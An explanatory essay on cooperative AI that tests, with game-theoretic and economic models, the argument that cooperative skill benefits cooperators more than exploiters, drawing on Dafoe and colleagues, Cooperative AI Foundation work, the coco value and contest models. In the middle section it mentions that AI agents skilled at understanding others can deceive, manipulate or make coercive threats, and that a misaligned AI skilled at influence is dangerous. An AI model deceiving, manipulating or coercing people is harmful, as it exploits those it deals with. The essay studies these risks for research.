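# The positive-sum argument that cooperative skill pays cooperators more than exploiters

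## The argument and its premises

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, especially when the parties' goals partly differ. Much of the research concerns *cooperative skill*, the capabilities that help agents reach and keep mutually beneficial outcomes, such as understanding others, communicating, and making commitments that others can rely on. Making agents better at cooperating may also make them better at cheating and extortion. An agent that understands its partner's needs also understands its partner's weaknesses, and it can use the ability to make binding commitments for threats as well as promises.

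The positive-sum argument is a reply to this worry. Its defenders reason that cooperation creates value, whereas exploitation only moves it from one holder to another, and that an exploiter can take no more than its victims have. If so, a skill useful for both cooperation and exploitation should benefit cooperators more than exploiters, and spreading it should be good on balance.

Cooperator and exploiter are roles that an agent takes in a given interaction. A *cooperator* acts to raise what the parties gain together and to share it by consent. An *exploiter* acts to gain at another's expense without consent, by force, threat or deceit. A trading agent can use the same skills to cooperate with its regular supplier and later to exploit a confused stranger.

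### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the joint surplus

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest game in which both roles appear. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two players who both follow that reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call the 5 the temptation and the 0 the sucker's payoff. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since each player then averages 2.5 per round.

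The *joint surplus* of an interaction is the total the parties gain compared with not dealing with each other. Suppose mutual defection is equivalent to not dealing, so each player gets 1. Mutual cooperation then yields a total of 6 instead of 2, a joint surplus of 4, or 2 per player.

A *transfer* makes one party richer by exactly what another loses. Defecting against a cooperator is not quite a transfer. Compared with mutual cooperation, the defector's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the cooperator's falls from 3 to 0, so two units change hands and one is lost. Compared with no deal, the defector gains 4 while the victim loses only 1, so most of the exploiter's gain did not exist until the victim cooperated. Even in this small model, the claim that "what the victims have" limits the exploiter is false unless that phrase includes what the victims are producing.

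The Prisoner's Dilemma is a *mixed-motive* game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both prefer getting 3 each to getting 1 each, but each would like to be the one who gets 5. In a *zero-sum* setting, such as two people dividing a fixed pot of money, one party's gain always equals the others' loss, so no one's skill can increase the total.

### The hypothesis of Dafoe and colleagues

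*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), the paper that laid out the field's agenda, gives an early and careful statement of the case for spreading cooperative skill. The statement appears in a discussion of what could go wrong. Cooperation can hurt those it leaves out, research on cooperative skill may improve coercion as a by-product, and cooperation often relies on coercion and competition, as when the threat of a lawsuit keeps the parties to a contract. As a baseline, the paper proposes the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, which states that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative competence "tend to be, on net, broadly welfare improving".

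The hypothesis covers only gains in cooperative skill that are both large and widely distributed, so it excludes the case where a single firm or state becomes a much better negotiator while others do not improve. The phrase "tend to" allows for exceptions even among gains that meet both conditions.

Dafoe and colleagues give two theoretical reasons and one historical one, beginning with the order of effects. Cooperation by definition improves the welfare of those who are cooperating, and harm to the excluded follows only indirectly. When many parties gain competence at once, they find it plausible that the total direct benefits will often outweigh the indirect harms. But although successful *cooperation* benefits the cooperators by definition, it is a further claim that agents will use greater *competence* to cooperate. Indirect harms can also be larger than direct benefits. A price-fixing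 cartel, for example, can cost its customers more than its members gain. Dafoe and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the strength of the argument depends on the social context and on the nature of the increase in competence, and they regard the matter as an important open question.

Dafoe and colleagues' other theoretical reason is that mutual gains in *coercive skill* should largely cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill should add up or even reinforce each other. Coercive skill is a capability that helps an agent take from others by threat or force. They expect mutual gains in it to have little effect, just as the balance between two chess players hardly shifts when both train. Cooperative skill differs because agents have an interest in helping their partners become better cooperators, but not better extortionists. They say this reasoning works best for coercion that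 only transfers wealth. For destructive capabilities, they rely on deterrence instead, citing nuclear-armed states, which have so far moderated their aggression against each other.

The nuclear example is weaker evidence than they take it to be. It is a single case, and the outcome in question would be rare and enormous, so several decades without it are little evidence about its odds. The chess analogy also has a gap, because two players who both train for a year have each spent that year. To tell whether coercive gains cancel in resources spent as well as in outcome, we would need a model of what the contest uses up.

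The historical reason is the "major transitions". In biology, these led from simple cells to complex ones, from single cells to multicellular organisms, from individuals to colonies, and from primates to human society. In culture, they led from tribes to cities, then to territorial states and globalisation. Dafoe and colleagues read this as a sign that larger cooperative structures have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

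The fact that a structure outcompeted its rivals doesn't show that it made the losers, or even its own members, better off. When a large state absorbs a small people, what looks like cooperation to the state can be conquest to the people absorbed. Parasites have also survived, though they live by exploiting others. Just before stating the hypothesis, the same paper remarks that competition between groups plausibly drove all of these transitions, and infers that it may be hard to train cooperative skill without also training coercion and competition. The record therefore supports the view that cooperation scales, but offers little evidence that we can have cooperation without the coercion and competition.

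Dafoe and colleagues present the hypothesis as something to investigate, so citing it as a finding would overstate their claim. They end the section by asking when exclusion and coercion outweigh the benefits, whether the answer depends on how power is distributed, and which capabilities are disproportionately useful for cooperation.

### The five premises

The hypothesis is about the welfare of everyone taken together. The positive-sum argument makes a bolder claim, that cooperative skill pays cooperators more than it pays exploiters, and the bolder claim needs more support. Laid out in full, it rests on five premises:

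1. **Cooperative skill enlarges the surplus.** Agents who understand each other, communicate and keep commitments find more mutually beneficial deals, or get more out of each.
2. **Exploitation only transfers.** What an exploiter gains, someone else loses, and nothing new comes into the world.
3. **Victims' holdings limit the take.** Nobody can extract more than there is to extract.
4. **Cooperators keep a good share of what they create.** A surplus that drains away to a landlord, a monopolist or a thief is no reward for having cooperated.
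5. **Coercive gains cancel when both sides have them.** Better threats meet better resistance to threats.

Dafoe and colleagues state the first and fifth premises more or less explicitly. They accept the second only for some kinds of coercion, since they recognise that other kinds are destructive. Their case for the hypothesis does not use the premises about the limit on the exploiter's take and the cooperators' share, and does not need them, because a claim about total welfare can be true regardless of who receives the gains.

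A little algebra shows how the premises hang together. Say that a gain in skill adds *s* to the surplus of each deal, that a cooperator keeps a share *k* of the addition, and that it makes *n* deals a year. Its yearly benefit is *n* × *k* × *s*. An exploiter with the same new skill takes an extra *t* from each of *m* victims, for a benefit of *m* × *t*. The argument needs the first product to be larger:

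*n* × *k* × *s* > *m* × *t*

Premise 1 makes *s* positive, and premise 4 keeps *k* away from zero. Victims' holdings limit *t*, and the cancelling of coercive gains lowers it further wherever the victims have also become more skilled. None of the five premises limits *m*, the number of victims. A cooperator who makes 20 deals a year, with an addition of 2 per deal and a half share, gains 20. An exploiter who takes an extra 4 from each of three victims gains 12, which is less than the cooperator gains, as the argument claims. With ten victims, the same exploiter gains 40, which is more than the cooperator gains.

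The step from who gains to whether the world is better off relies on the premise that exploitation only transfers value. The inequality does not include this premise. If exploitation also destroys value, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the damage is greater than the exploiter's private gain.

The first premise, that skill enlarges the surplus, probably holds for agents with the same goals. Dafoe and colleagues add that nearly every situation involves some common interest. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. This count does not show how often each kind of game occurs, though Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare in real life too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a later report from the Cooperative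 AI Foundation, the charity that funds much of the field, is more guarded about mixed motives. It expects coordination failures among agents with the same objectives to tend to ease as general capabilities such as communication improve, but warns in a footnote that results may get worse where the agents' own objectives pull against the desired outcome. General capabilities are a wider class than cooperative skill, but the two overlap heavily, since both include communicating and reasoning about others. The premise therefore needs to specify the kind of setting in which the skill is used.

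### Three meanings of "yields more"

Suppose that all five premises hold. "Cooperation yields more than exploitation" could still mean any of three things, and they can disagree.

If 100 cooperators create 120 units of new wealth in a year and 5 exploiters take 20 of those units, the cooperators keep 100, or 1 each, and the exploiters get 4 each. The cooperators as a group gain five times as much as the exploiters, although each cooperator gains only a quarter as much as each exploiter.

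Growth relative to rivals is another measure, and it depends on starting wealth. If all 105 agents began with 10 units, the cooperators' wealth grew by 10% and the exploiters' by 40%, and the exploiters' share of all wealth rose from 4.8% to 6.0%. If the exploiters began with 100 units each and the cooperators still had 10, the exploiters' gain of 4 units each was only 4% growth, and their share fell from 33.3% to 32.1%.

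| Meaning of "yields more" | 100 cooperators | 5 exploiters | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 100 | 20 | Cooperators |
| Gain per head | 1 | 4 | Exploiters |
| Growth, everyone starting with 10 | 10% | 40% | Exploiters |
| Growth, exploiters starting with 100 | 10% | 4% | Cooperators |

The right measure depends on the question. Gain per head is the most useful for an agent deciding whether to cooperate or exploit. For someone concerned about who will hold power in fifty years, relative growth is more useful. Total gain for the group is the easiest figure for defenders of cooperation to produce, but it is the least informative about incentives because it grows with the number of cooperators, even if none of them is doing well.

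A rise in *everyone's* total welfare is even weaker evidence of who gains more, and the Prisoner's Dilemma makes this precise. In a large population, suppose a fraction *p* always cooperates, the rest always defect, and strangers meet at random for a single round. A cooperator earns 3 from another cooperator and nothing from a defector, for an average of 3*p*. A defector earns 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, for an average of 1 + 4*p*. The average over the whole population is 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

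That last expression climbs all the way from 1, when nobody cooperates, to 3, when everybody does. Every defector who converts to cooperation makes the population richer. Yet 1 + 4*p* is larger than 3*p* for every possible *p*, so the defectors are ahead per head in every mixture. At 90% cooperators, for instance, the cooperators average 2.7 and the defectors 4.6. (As a group, the cooperators out-earn the defectors once they make up about 65% of the population, which again is mostly a fact about head counts.)

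Evidence for Dafoe and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore not yet evidence for the positive-sum argument. Broad gains in cooperative skill could raise welfare substantially while exploiters still gained more than cooperators. If agents drift towards the most rewarding strategy, such a population will not stay cooperative for long. The model is deliberately harsh, since its agents never meet the same partner twice and cannot refuse to deal. Defending the positive-sum argument will require loosening those assumptions.

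### Capability, propensity and the Foundation's position

The fraction *p* in that model measures what agents tend to do (their *propensity*), not what they have the skill to do (their *capability*). Two players who understand the Prisoner's Dilemma perfectly may both defect, possibly because they understand it.

If everyone in the population becomes more skilled, so that a cooperating partner is worth one unit more to whoever deals with it, the payoff for mutual cooperation rises to 4 and the temptation payoff rises to 6. When a share *p* of agents cooperate, the average cooperator now gets 4*p* and the average defector 1 + 5*p*, so both have gained exactly *p*. The size of the gain therefore depends entirely on the propensity to cooperate, which the new skill did not change. Everyone gains 0.9 if 90% of agents cooperate, but only 0.1 if 10% do. In this model, a widely shared gain in competence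 makes everyone better off, as the hypothesis predicts, but the claim that the skill benefits cooperators more is false, because exploiters gain the same amount and keep their lead.

Funders of research in this area have moved some way towards treating the matter like this. One of them, the Cooperative AI Foundation, started with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes Dafoe as one of the foundation's founders. He and Thore Graepel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, are trustees, and three of their co-authors on it are advisors, so the foundation's caution about cooperative skill comes from inside the field.

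*Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (Clifton and Martin, 2022), a talk given in the Foundation's seminar series in March 2022, discussed what the Foundation should support. Jesse Clifton was then an analyst at the Foundation and is now a trustee; Sammy Martin was a doctoral student at King's College London. They observed that skills that help an agent perform well among other agents can lower social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. An agent that understands others can more easily deceive and manipulate them, and one that can commit to a peaceful agreement can also commit to a threat. Clifton and Martin argued that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously *dual-use*, meaning useful for harm as well as good. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and added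 that nobody could tell whether it was happening without a rigorous way to define and measure it.

Clifton and Martin's position differs from the broad-competence hypothesis of 2020, which holds that the side effects of a general rise in skill mostly resolve without intervention. They recommend choosing which skills to advance, which only makes sense if some skills have side effects that need intervention. The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted the recommendation in its mission statement, where it defines cooperative capabilities as those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments and says that it wants them to advance faster than dual-use ones. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) repeats the recommendation for research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

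Measuring whether the skill favours cooperators or exploiters has proved harder. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduces a variant of the board game Diplomacy, which normally rewards deceiving and undermining the other players. The variant is meant to make skilled play depend more on capabilities that promote cooperation among all players than on other capabilities. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) takes a related approach. It scores an agent across many partners and environments, using only settings where the agent does well if, and only if, it seizes opportunities for mutual gain. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can create surplus. But a high score in these settings is not evidence of which role the skill favours, because the test leaves out settings where the agent could use the same understanding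 of its partners to exploit them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's recent funding priorities are consistent with a field that regards this question as unresolved. In its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, the Foundation tells applicants to distinguish capabilities from propensities and warns that many capabilities are dual-use. It invites rigorous arguments about whether particular capabilities are desirable in AI systems, studies of how far differential development is possible, and research on what happens when some agents are much more capable than others. *Research Grants 2025* (2025), another of its calls, lists capabilities and propensities as the two areas with especially high priority. The Foundation has also given Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop measures of coercive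 capability in AI systems. The project's premise is that some of what enables coercion, such as the ability to make credible commitments, is also essential to cooperation.

*Back-fire Risks*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, states that "essentially all the capabilities that provide influence over others" are dual-use. Its examples include commitment, theory of mind, and sanctioning, the ability to punish. Social norms collapse when nobody can enforce them, so even the ability to punish, which seems undesirable in an AI system, can support cooperation. If the statement is right, very few skills are purely cooperative, and differential progress has to mean favouring skills that help cooperation more than they help exploitation. The Foundation acknowledges in the same unit that it is not yet clear what this looks like in practice, and advises researchers to err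 on the side of caution before publishing.

Its main reason for caution is that an AI system with goals at odds with people's would be far more dangerous if it were also very good at influencing them. In terms of the five premises, only one side would have the skill, so nothing would cancel out the coercive gains. This case also falls outside the 2020 hypothesis, which covers only gains that are broadly shared.

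## Skills that create value and skills that move it

The same skill can add to what two parties have between them and also change how they divide it. Judging the positive-sum argument requires measuring these effects separately, and game theory has a tool for that. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) show that if two players can pay each other in money or something like it, any game between them splits into a part where their interests coincide and a part where their interests are wholly opposed.

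The split is simple arithmetic. In the common-interest half, both players receive the average of their two payoffs. In the zero-sum half, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Adding the halves together gives back the original game. The Prisoner's Dilemma splits like this, with player 1's payoff first:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Common-interest half | Zero-sum half |
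|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, +2.5 |
| Only player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | +2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Kalai and Kalai put a value on each half. In the common-interest half, the players pick the best row, which is worth 3 to each. In the zero-sum half, each player maximizes its payoff against an opponent trying to minimize it. Defecting is better there whatever the other player does, so both defect and the value is 0. The *coco value* (short for "cooperative-competitive") is the sum of the two values, here 3 each.

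The zero-sum half is a hypothetical contest that measures which player could do more damage to the other, and its result sets a payment between them. In an example from the paper, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. If they choose the same place, they split the customers. Seller 1 makes $1 per hot dog and seller 2 makes $2. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $50 and $100. They would earn the most in total with seller 1 at the airport and seller 2 at the beach, but then seller 1 would make only $40 and would rather stay at the beach. Under the coco value, seller 2 pays seller 1 $55, which leaves them with $95 and $145, each $45 more than without a deal.

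The coco value can be read as giving each player what it would get if both carried out their best threats, plus half of their combined gain from agreeing instead.

The coco value rests on strong assumptions. In a short companion paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai point out that the players must be able to make binding agreements with side payments, and that the value treats them as neutral towards risk. The players must also be able to commit to their threats. Kalai and Kalai offer the value mainly to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome, and don't claim that it describes what people do. The restriction to two players may matter less, since *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a more general value that coincides with the coco value when there are two. The numbers below therefore show how a skill would change the division between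 competent bargainers with enforceable contracts. Because this setting favours the positive-sum argument, it is a good place to look for weaknesses in that argument.

### Five versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a cooperative skill raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 each to 4 each, and a coercive skill changes the payoffs for mutual defection from 1 each to 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. The coercive skill is a pure transfer, because the total from mutual defection is 2 with or without it.

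| New skill | Both cooperate | Both defect | Best total | Zero-sum half, to player 1 | Coco value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperative | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 8 | 0 | 4, 4 |
| Coercive, player 1 only | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 6 | 1 | 4, 2 |
| Coercive, both players | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Dual-use, player 1 only | 4, 4 | 2, 0 | 8 | 1 | 5, 3 |

The two players share the gain from the cooperative skill equally, as its defenders hope. When only player 1 has the coercive skill, the players still cooperate and produce 6, but player 2 gives player 1 a tribute of 1. Player 1 never carries out the threat, so an outsider would see peaceful trade at slightly unusual prices. Once player 2 acquires the same coercive skill, the tribute disappears, as Dafoe and colleagues expect when both sides gain in coercion.

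The last row matters most because so many skills are dual-use. When only player 1 has such a skill, the total rises by 2 and player 1 gets all of it, while player 2 stays at 3. In general, the holder gets half of the increase in the total plus the whole shift in the zero-sum half, and the other party gets half of the increase minus that shift. If the shift is more than half of the increase, the other party ends up worse off even though the total has risen. For example, if the fight had left player 1 with 2.5 and player 2 with −0.5, the coco values would have been 5.5 and 2.5.

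If both players have the dual-use skill, the coercive effects cancel and each gets 4. The total is 8 whether one player has the skill or both do, so in this model the spread of the skill changes who gains but not total welfare. Dafoe and colleagues attach the requirement that gains be widely distributed to a claim about welfare, but it is therefore even more important to the claim that cooperators come out ahead. It is also hard to classify player 1 in the last row as a cooperator or an exploiter, because player 1 creates a surplus and extorts the other party's share of it in the same deal.

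Another remedy, besides spreading the skill, is to guarantee each player a payoff of 1 if they fail to agree. A court could provide this guarantee, or simply the freedom to walk away. Neither player can then threaten the other, so the coercive skill is worthless, and the dual-use skill yields 4 for each player even when only player 1 has it.

The argument's first premise, that cooperative skill enlarges the surplus, seems to hold in this setting, but only because the players can make binding agreements. Having more options never lowers the best total that two players can agree on. One of the axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive the coco value is that removing an action from a player cannot raise that player's value. Neither guarantee holds without binding agreements. For example, two players who could only cooperate would get 3 each, but if both can also defect, they get 1 each. Agents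 can turn most other skills into surplus if they can make commitments, but without that ability, being more capable may leave them worse off.

### What rivals spend to stay level

Coercive skills cancelled so neatly in the table because threats cost nothing to prepare. Armies, lawyers and lobbyists do cost something. Economists study these costs with a *contest function*, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The commonest version, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set it out, gives side 1 this chance of winning:

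*p*₁ = *G*₁ᵐ / (*G*₁ᵐ + *G*₂ᵐ)

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are what the two sides spend on "guns", and *m* measures how decisive the spending is. A side that outspends its rival four to one wins 67% of the time if *m* is 0.5 and 80% of the time if *m* is 1.

If everybody's guns become twice as effective, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor, so the odds do not change. Neither side has a new reason to spend more or less, either. The comparison between equal gains in force and two chess players who both train therefore holds up fairly well.

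Gains in decisiveness are another matter. Let two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, each choosing its spending to maximise its expected winnings minus its costs. When they are level at *G* each, one more unit of spending raises a side's chance of winning by *m*/(4*G*). It is worth spending more as long as *V* × *m*/(4*G*) is greater than 1, so both stop at

*G* = *mV*/4

For a prize of 100 and an *m* of 0.5, each side spends 12.5, so together they use up 25% of the prize. At an *m* of 1, each spends 25 and together they use up 50%. In both cases each side wins half the time, as it would if neither had spent anything. Both would prefer to disarm and split the prize, but then the first to pick up even a very small weapon would almost certainly win, so someone has to enforce the arrangement.

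Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a derivation in which a higher *m*, meaning a more decisive contest, corresponds to less random noise in deciding the winner. A skill that reduces the role of luck, such as aiming more accurately or predicting better what will sway a judge, should then raise *m* for everyone. If so, the fifth premise (that coercive gains cancel) holds for gains in force but not for gains in precision. How much this matters in practice is hard to tell, because Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions when they wrote. The formula also treats all the spending as waste, which overstates the waste in some contests. For example, two litigants who pay for better evidence may help the court find the truth.

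Counterintuitively, the model implies that an unequal distribution of coercive skill can leave more total wealth than an equal one, with nearly all of it going to the stronger side. Suppose that each unit of player 1's spending counts for four times as much as player 2's, with *m* at 1 and a prize of 100. Both sides then spend 16, and player 1 wins 80% of the time. After costs, player 1 expects 64 and player 2 expects 4. The contest uses up 32, compared with 50 between equals, because the weaker side has less reason to fight and the stronger side can win without spending as much.

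Opportunities for cooperation can make a contest worse. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya 2026) describes a country in which two groups contest some of the land. Land yields oil, and labour yields either butter or guns. Each group spends a quarter of the contested land's value on guns, as the formula predicts for an *m* of 1. Foreign trade, normally a source of mutual benefit, can leave this country worse off. If the world price of oil is somewhat above the domestic price, opening to trade makes the land more valuable, so the groups arm more heavily, and the extra guns cost more than trade brings in.

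Suppose an economy has 100 units of land, all of it contested, 100 units of labour, and people who care equally about the two goods. Opening up to a world price 50% above the home price raises the share of labour that goes into guns from a third to a half and lowers welfare by about 8%. When the world price is below the home price, trade brings its usual gains and also makes the land less worth fighting for. So the first premise can fail even when every trade is voluntary, if trade raises the value of something that nobody securely owns.

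### Deterrence

In the contests discussed so far, the two sides waste effort but leave the prize intact. Many weapons destroy the prize as well. For these, Dafoe and colleagues appeal to deterrence, arguing that neither side will attack if both can do terrible damage.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas list the destructiveness of war and a dislike of risk among the reasons why adversaries may prefer to settle. But adversaries who settle this way do not disarm, because arms also improve a side's bargaining position. Deterrence can therefore prevent fighting without ending the spending on arms.

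It also prevents the fighting only under certain conditions. Suppose an attacker expects to gain *g* from a successful attack and to lose *d* if the victim retaliates, which happens with probability *r*. The attacker holds back if

*r* × *d* > *g*

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the chance of retaliation, *r*, has to exceed 10% to deter an attack. If both sides double their destructive power, the loss becomes 200 and a chance of just over 5% is enough, so equal gains in destructive skill seem to make both sides safer as long as *r* stays the same. But those gains may also lower *r*. A weapon accurate enough to destroy the other side's weapons on the ground could bring it down from 50% to 4%. The expected loss would then be 8, less than the gain from attacking. Anonymity also lowers *r*, since a victim who can't tell who attacked has nobody to retaliate against.

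Caring about the future does not necessarily make parties more peaceful either, even though it gives them more to lose. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that winning a war may change the balance of power for a long time, while a series of short-term settlements does not. A party that gives the future enough weight may therefore choose to fight now, even though settling would be better in the short run. This can happen without misunderstanding or irrationality on either side.

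Deterrence also has to keep working. If it has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, the chance of at least one failure in fifty years is about 40%. So whether it is harmless for both sides to get better at destruction depends on how bad a failure would be.

### Why theft is worse than a transfer

The second premise was that exploitation only transfers value. Economists long took a similar view of theft, reasoning that society is no poorer because the thief gains what the victim loses. Gordon Tullock disputed this in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). He argued that the transfer itself may not make society poorer, but the chance to steal draws people into theft, and the risk of being robbed leads others to spend money on protection. In *The Cost of Transfers* (1971), he applied the same reasoning to bargaining, charity, government redistribution and war.

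Suppose a burglar puts 30 worth of time and tools into stealing goods worth 100 from a street where the residents have already spent 60 on locks and alarms. The burglar is 70 better off, and the residents are 160 worse off. Together they have lost 90, even though the stolen goods are undamaged.

Buying a lock can be sensible for each resident. Steven Shavell's *Individual precautions to prevent theft* (1991) assumes that potential victims choose precautions to minimise the sum of their expected losses and their spending on precautions. Some precautions, however, only send the thief to another house. The lock then protects its buyer, but the residents as a group have paid for it and still suffered a burglary.

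Skaperdas and Vaidya have gathered estimates of how large such costs are across whole economies. They compare them with the losses that economics courses usually emphasise, those from taxes and trade barriers distorting people's choices. The estimates they cite for taxation run from 0.5% to 2.48% of GDP, and those for trade restrictions from 0.01% to 0.2%. The costs of conflict include:

- **Military spending:** about 2.3% of world GDP in 2023.
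- **War:** a cumulative loss of 13% of GDP over the ten years after a conflict begins, or 20% for civil wars.
- **Organised crime:** a 16% reduction in GDP per person in two regions of southern Italy after mafia activity intensified there.
- **Conflict in general:** an average of 8% of long-run consumption across a large sample of countries, and around half of consumption in many poor ones.

Skaperdas and Vaidya conclude that conflict costs far more than the usual distortions, such as those from taxes and tariffs. The broad estimates support this, although military spending alone falls slightly short of the highest figure for taxation. The comparison is imperfect because military budgets are gross outlays, part of which buys protection against losses that would otherwise occur, whereas the figures for taxes and tariffs are net losses. Some conflict also isn't exploitation in the sense used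 here, since people fight over religion, ethnicity and who should govern. The figures therefore don't measure the cost of exploitation, but they make it very hard to believe that taking things by force usually just transfers wealth without destroying any.

If exploitation destroys value, the premise that it only moves value fails, but the argument about total welfare gets stronger. A skill that leads people to cooperate instead of exploiting each other then creates a surplus and also avoids the losses from fighting over value. This strengthens the case that Dafoe and colleagues make for broad gains in cooperative skill, as long as those gains shift behaviour towards cooperation.

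The damage exploitation does to total welfare doesn't show that cooperators gain *more* than exploiters. An exploiter's profit depends on what it takes and what it spends, and the rest of the damage falls on other people. For example, a cooperator might gain 20 a year from a new skill and an exploiter 12. If the cooperator then has to spend 10 a year guarding its property, and the exploiter still takes as much as before, the cooperator's gain falls to 10, less than the exploiter's. If the exploiter instead has to spend an extra 10, perhaps on getting past better locks, its gain falls to 2. Total welfare falls by 10 in both cases, but only the second makes exploitation less attractive.

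## Who keeps the surplus that cooperators create

A cooperator that adds 10 to the value of a deal and keeps only 1 has little reason to get better at cooperating. The positive-sum argument therefore needs its fourth premise, that cooperators keep a good share of what they create. How much they keep depends largely on what each party could do without a deal.

### Bargaining and outside options

A party's *outside option* is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed dividing the proceeds of a deal so as to maximise the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If they are dividing money and are neutral towards risk, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus. With a total of *S* to divide and outside options of *d*₁ and *d*₂, party 1 gets

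*d*₁ + (*S* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

The coco value has the same form, with the result of both players' best threats in place of the outside options.

Suppose a designer and a manufacturer can earn 10 together or 2 each alone. If they split the surplus of 6 evenly, each ends up with 5. Then suppose the designer finds a way to leave the manufacturer with nothing if the talks fail, perhaps by threatening a lawsuit. Splitting the surplus evenly now gives the designer 6 and the manufacturer 4, although they still earn 10 together and nobody goes to court.

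According to the formula, party 1 gains half a unit either by adding one unit to the total or by taking one unit off the other party's outside option, so this kind of bargaining rewards threats and production equally. The designer's threat even raises the calculated joint surplus from 6 to 8, because not dealing has become worse. Measuring the benefits of cooperation by that surplus would therefore treat the threat as an improvement.

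Some businesses make almost all their money from threats of this kind. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, give the example of "patent trolls", companies that make no goods but hold patents and threaten to sue over them.

Nash's formula takes the outside options as given, but parties often put effort into changing them. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, a collection of his essays on conflict, the economist Jack Hirshleifer argues that the possibility of a fight influences every settlement. For example, what a country can get by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war. To find out who keeps the surplus, we need a model in which agents also choose how heavily to arm.

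### Producing or taking

Economists use *appropriation* to mean effort spent taking what others have produced or guarding one's own product. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, analysed agents who choose between production and coercion when nobody has a secure claim to anything. He found that these agents can cooperate even if they meet only once, and that one can dominate another while they cooperate. Other things being equal, an agent whose resources contribute more to production has less power.

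A simple version of the model, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out, shows why. Agents A and B each have one unit of effort. A puts *x* into arms and B puts *y*, and both use the rest to produce. A produces *a* per unit of effort and B produces *b*. Everything they produce goes into a common pool:

*Y* = *a*(1 − *x*) + *b*(1 − *y*)

Each agent's share of the pool equals its share of the arms, so A gets *x*/(*x* + *y*) of *Y*. (This is the contest function from the previous section with *m* at 1.)

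Arming a little more gives A a larger share of a smaller pool. A stops when the gain from the larger share equals A's part of the lost output, and B does the same. These are the first-order conditions:

A: *Y* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *a* × *x*/(*x* + *y*)

B: *Y* × *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = *b* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)

Dividing A's condition by B's and rearranging gives

*y*/*x* = √(*a*/*b*)

When *a* is larger than *b*, A gives up more output than B for each extra unit of arms. This gives B a comparative advantage in taking, so B, the less productive agent, arms more.

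The table shows what happens as A becomes more productive while B still produces 1 per unit of effort. The figures were calculated for this report from the conditions above.

| A's output per unit of effort | A's arms | B's arms | Total output | A's income | B's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 1.27 |

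When A's productivity rises from 2 to 3, total output rises by 0.5. A's share rises by 0.11 and B's by 0.39, so B gets 78% of the gain from A's new skill. If A's productivity rises above about 5.8, B stops producing and lives on what it can take from A.

A's income rises at every step, so A would accept the new skill if it were free. But A would not pay 0.2 to acquire it, even though the skill would add 0.5 to what the two agents have. When nobody's output is secure, agents will therefore invest too little in cooperative skill, and the surplus that the argument depends on may never appear.

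If A and B both become twice as productive, both incomes double. This fits Dafoe and colleagues' claim that broad gains in skill raise welfare. But the division of income doesn't change, so the less productive agent still gets more.

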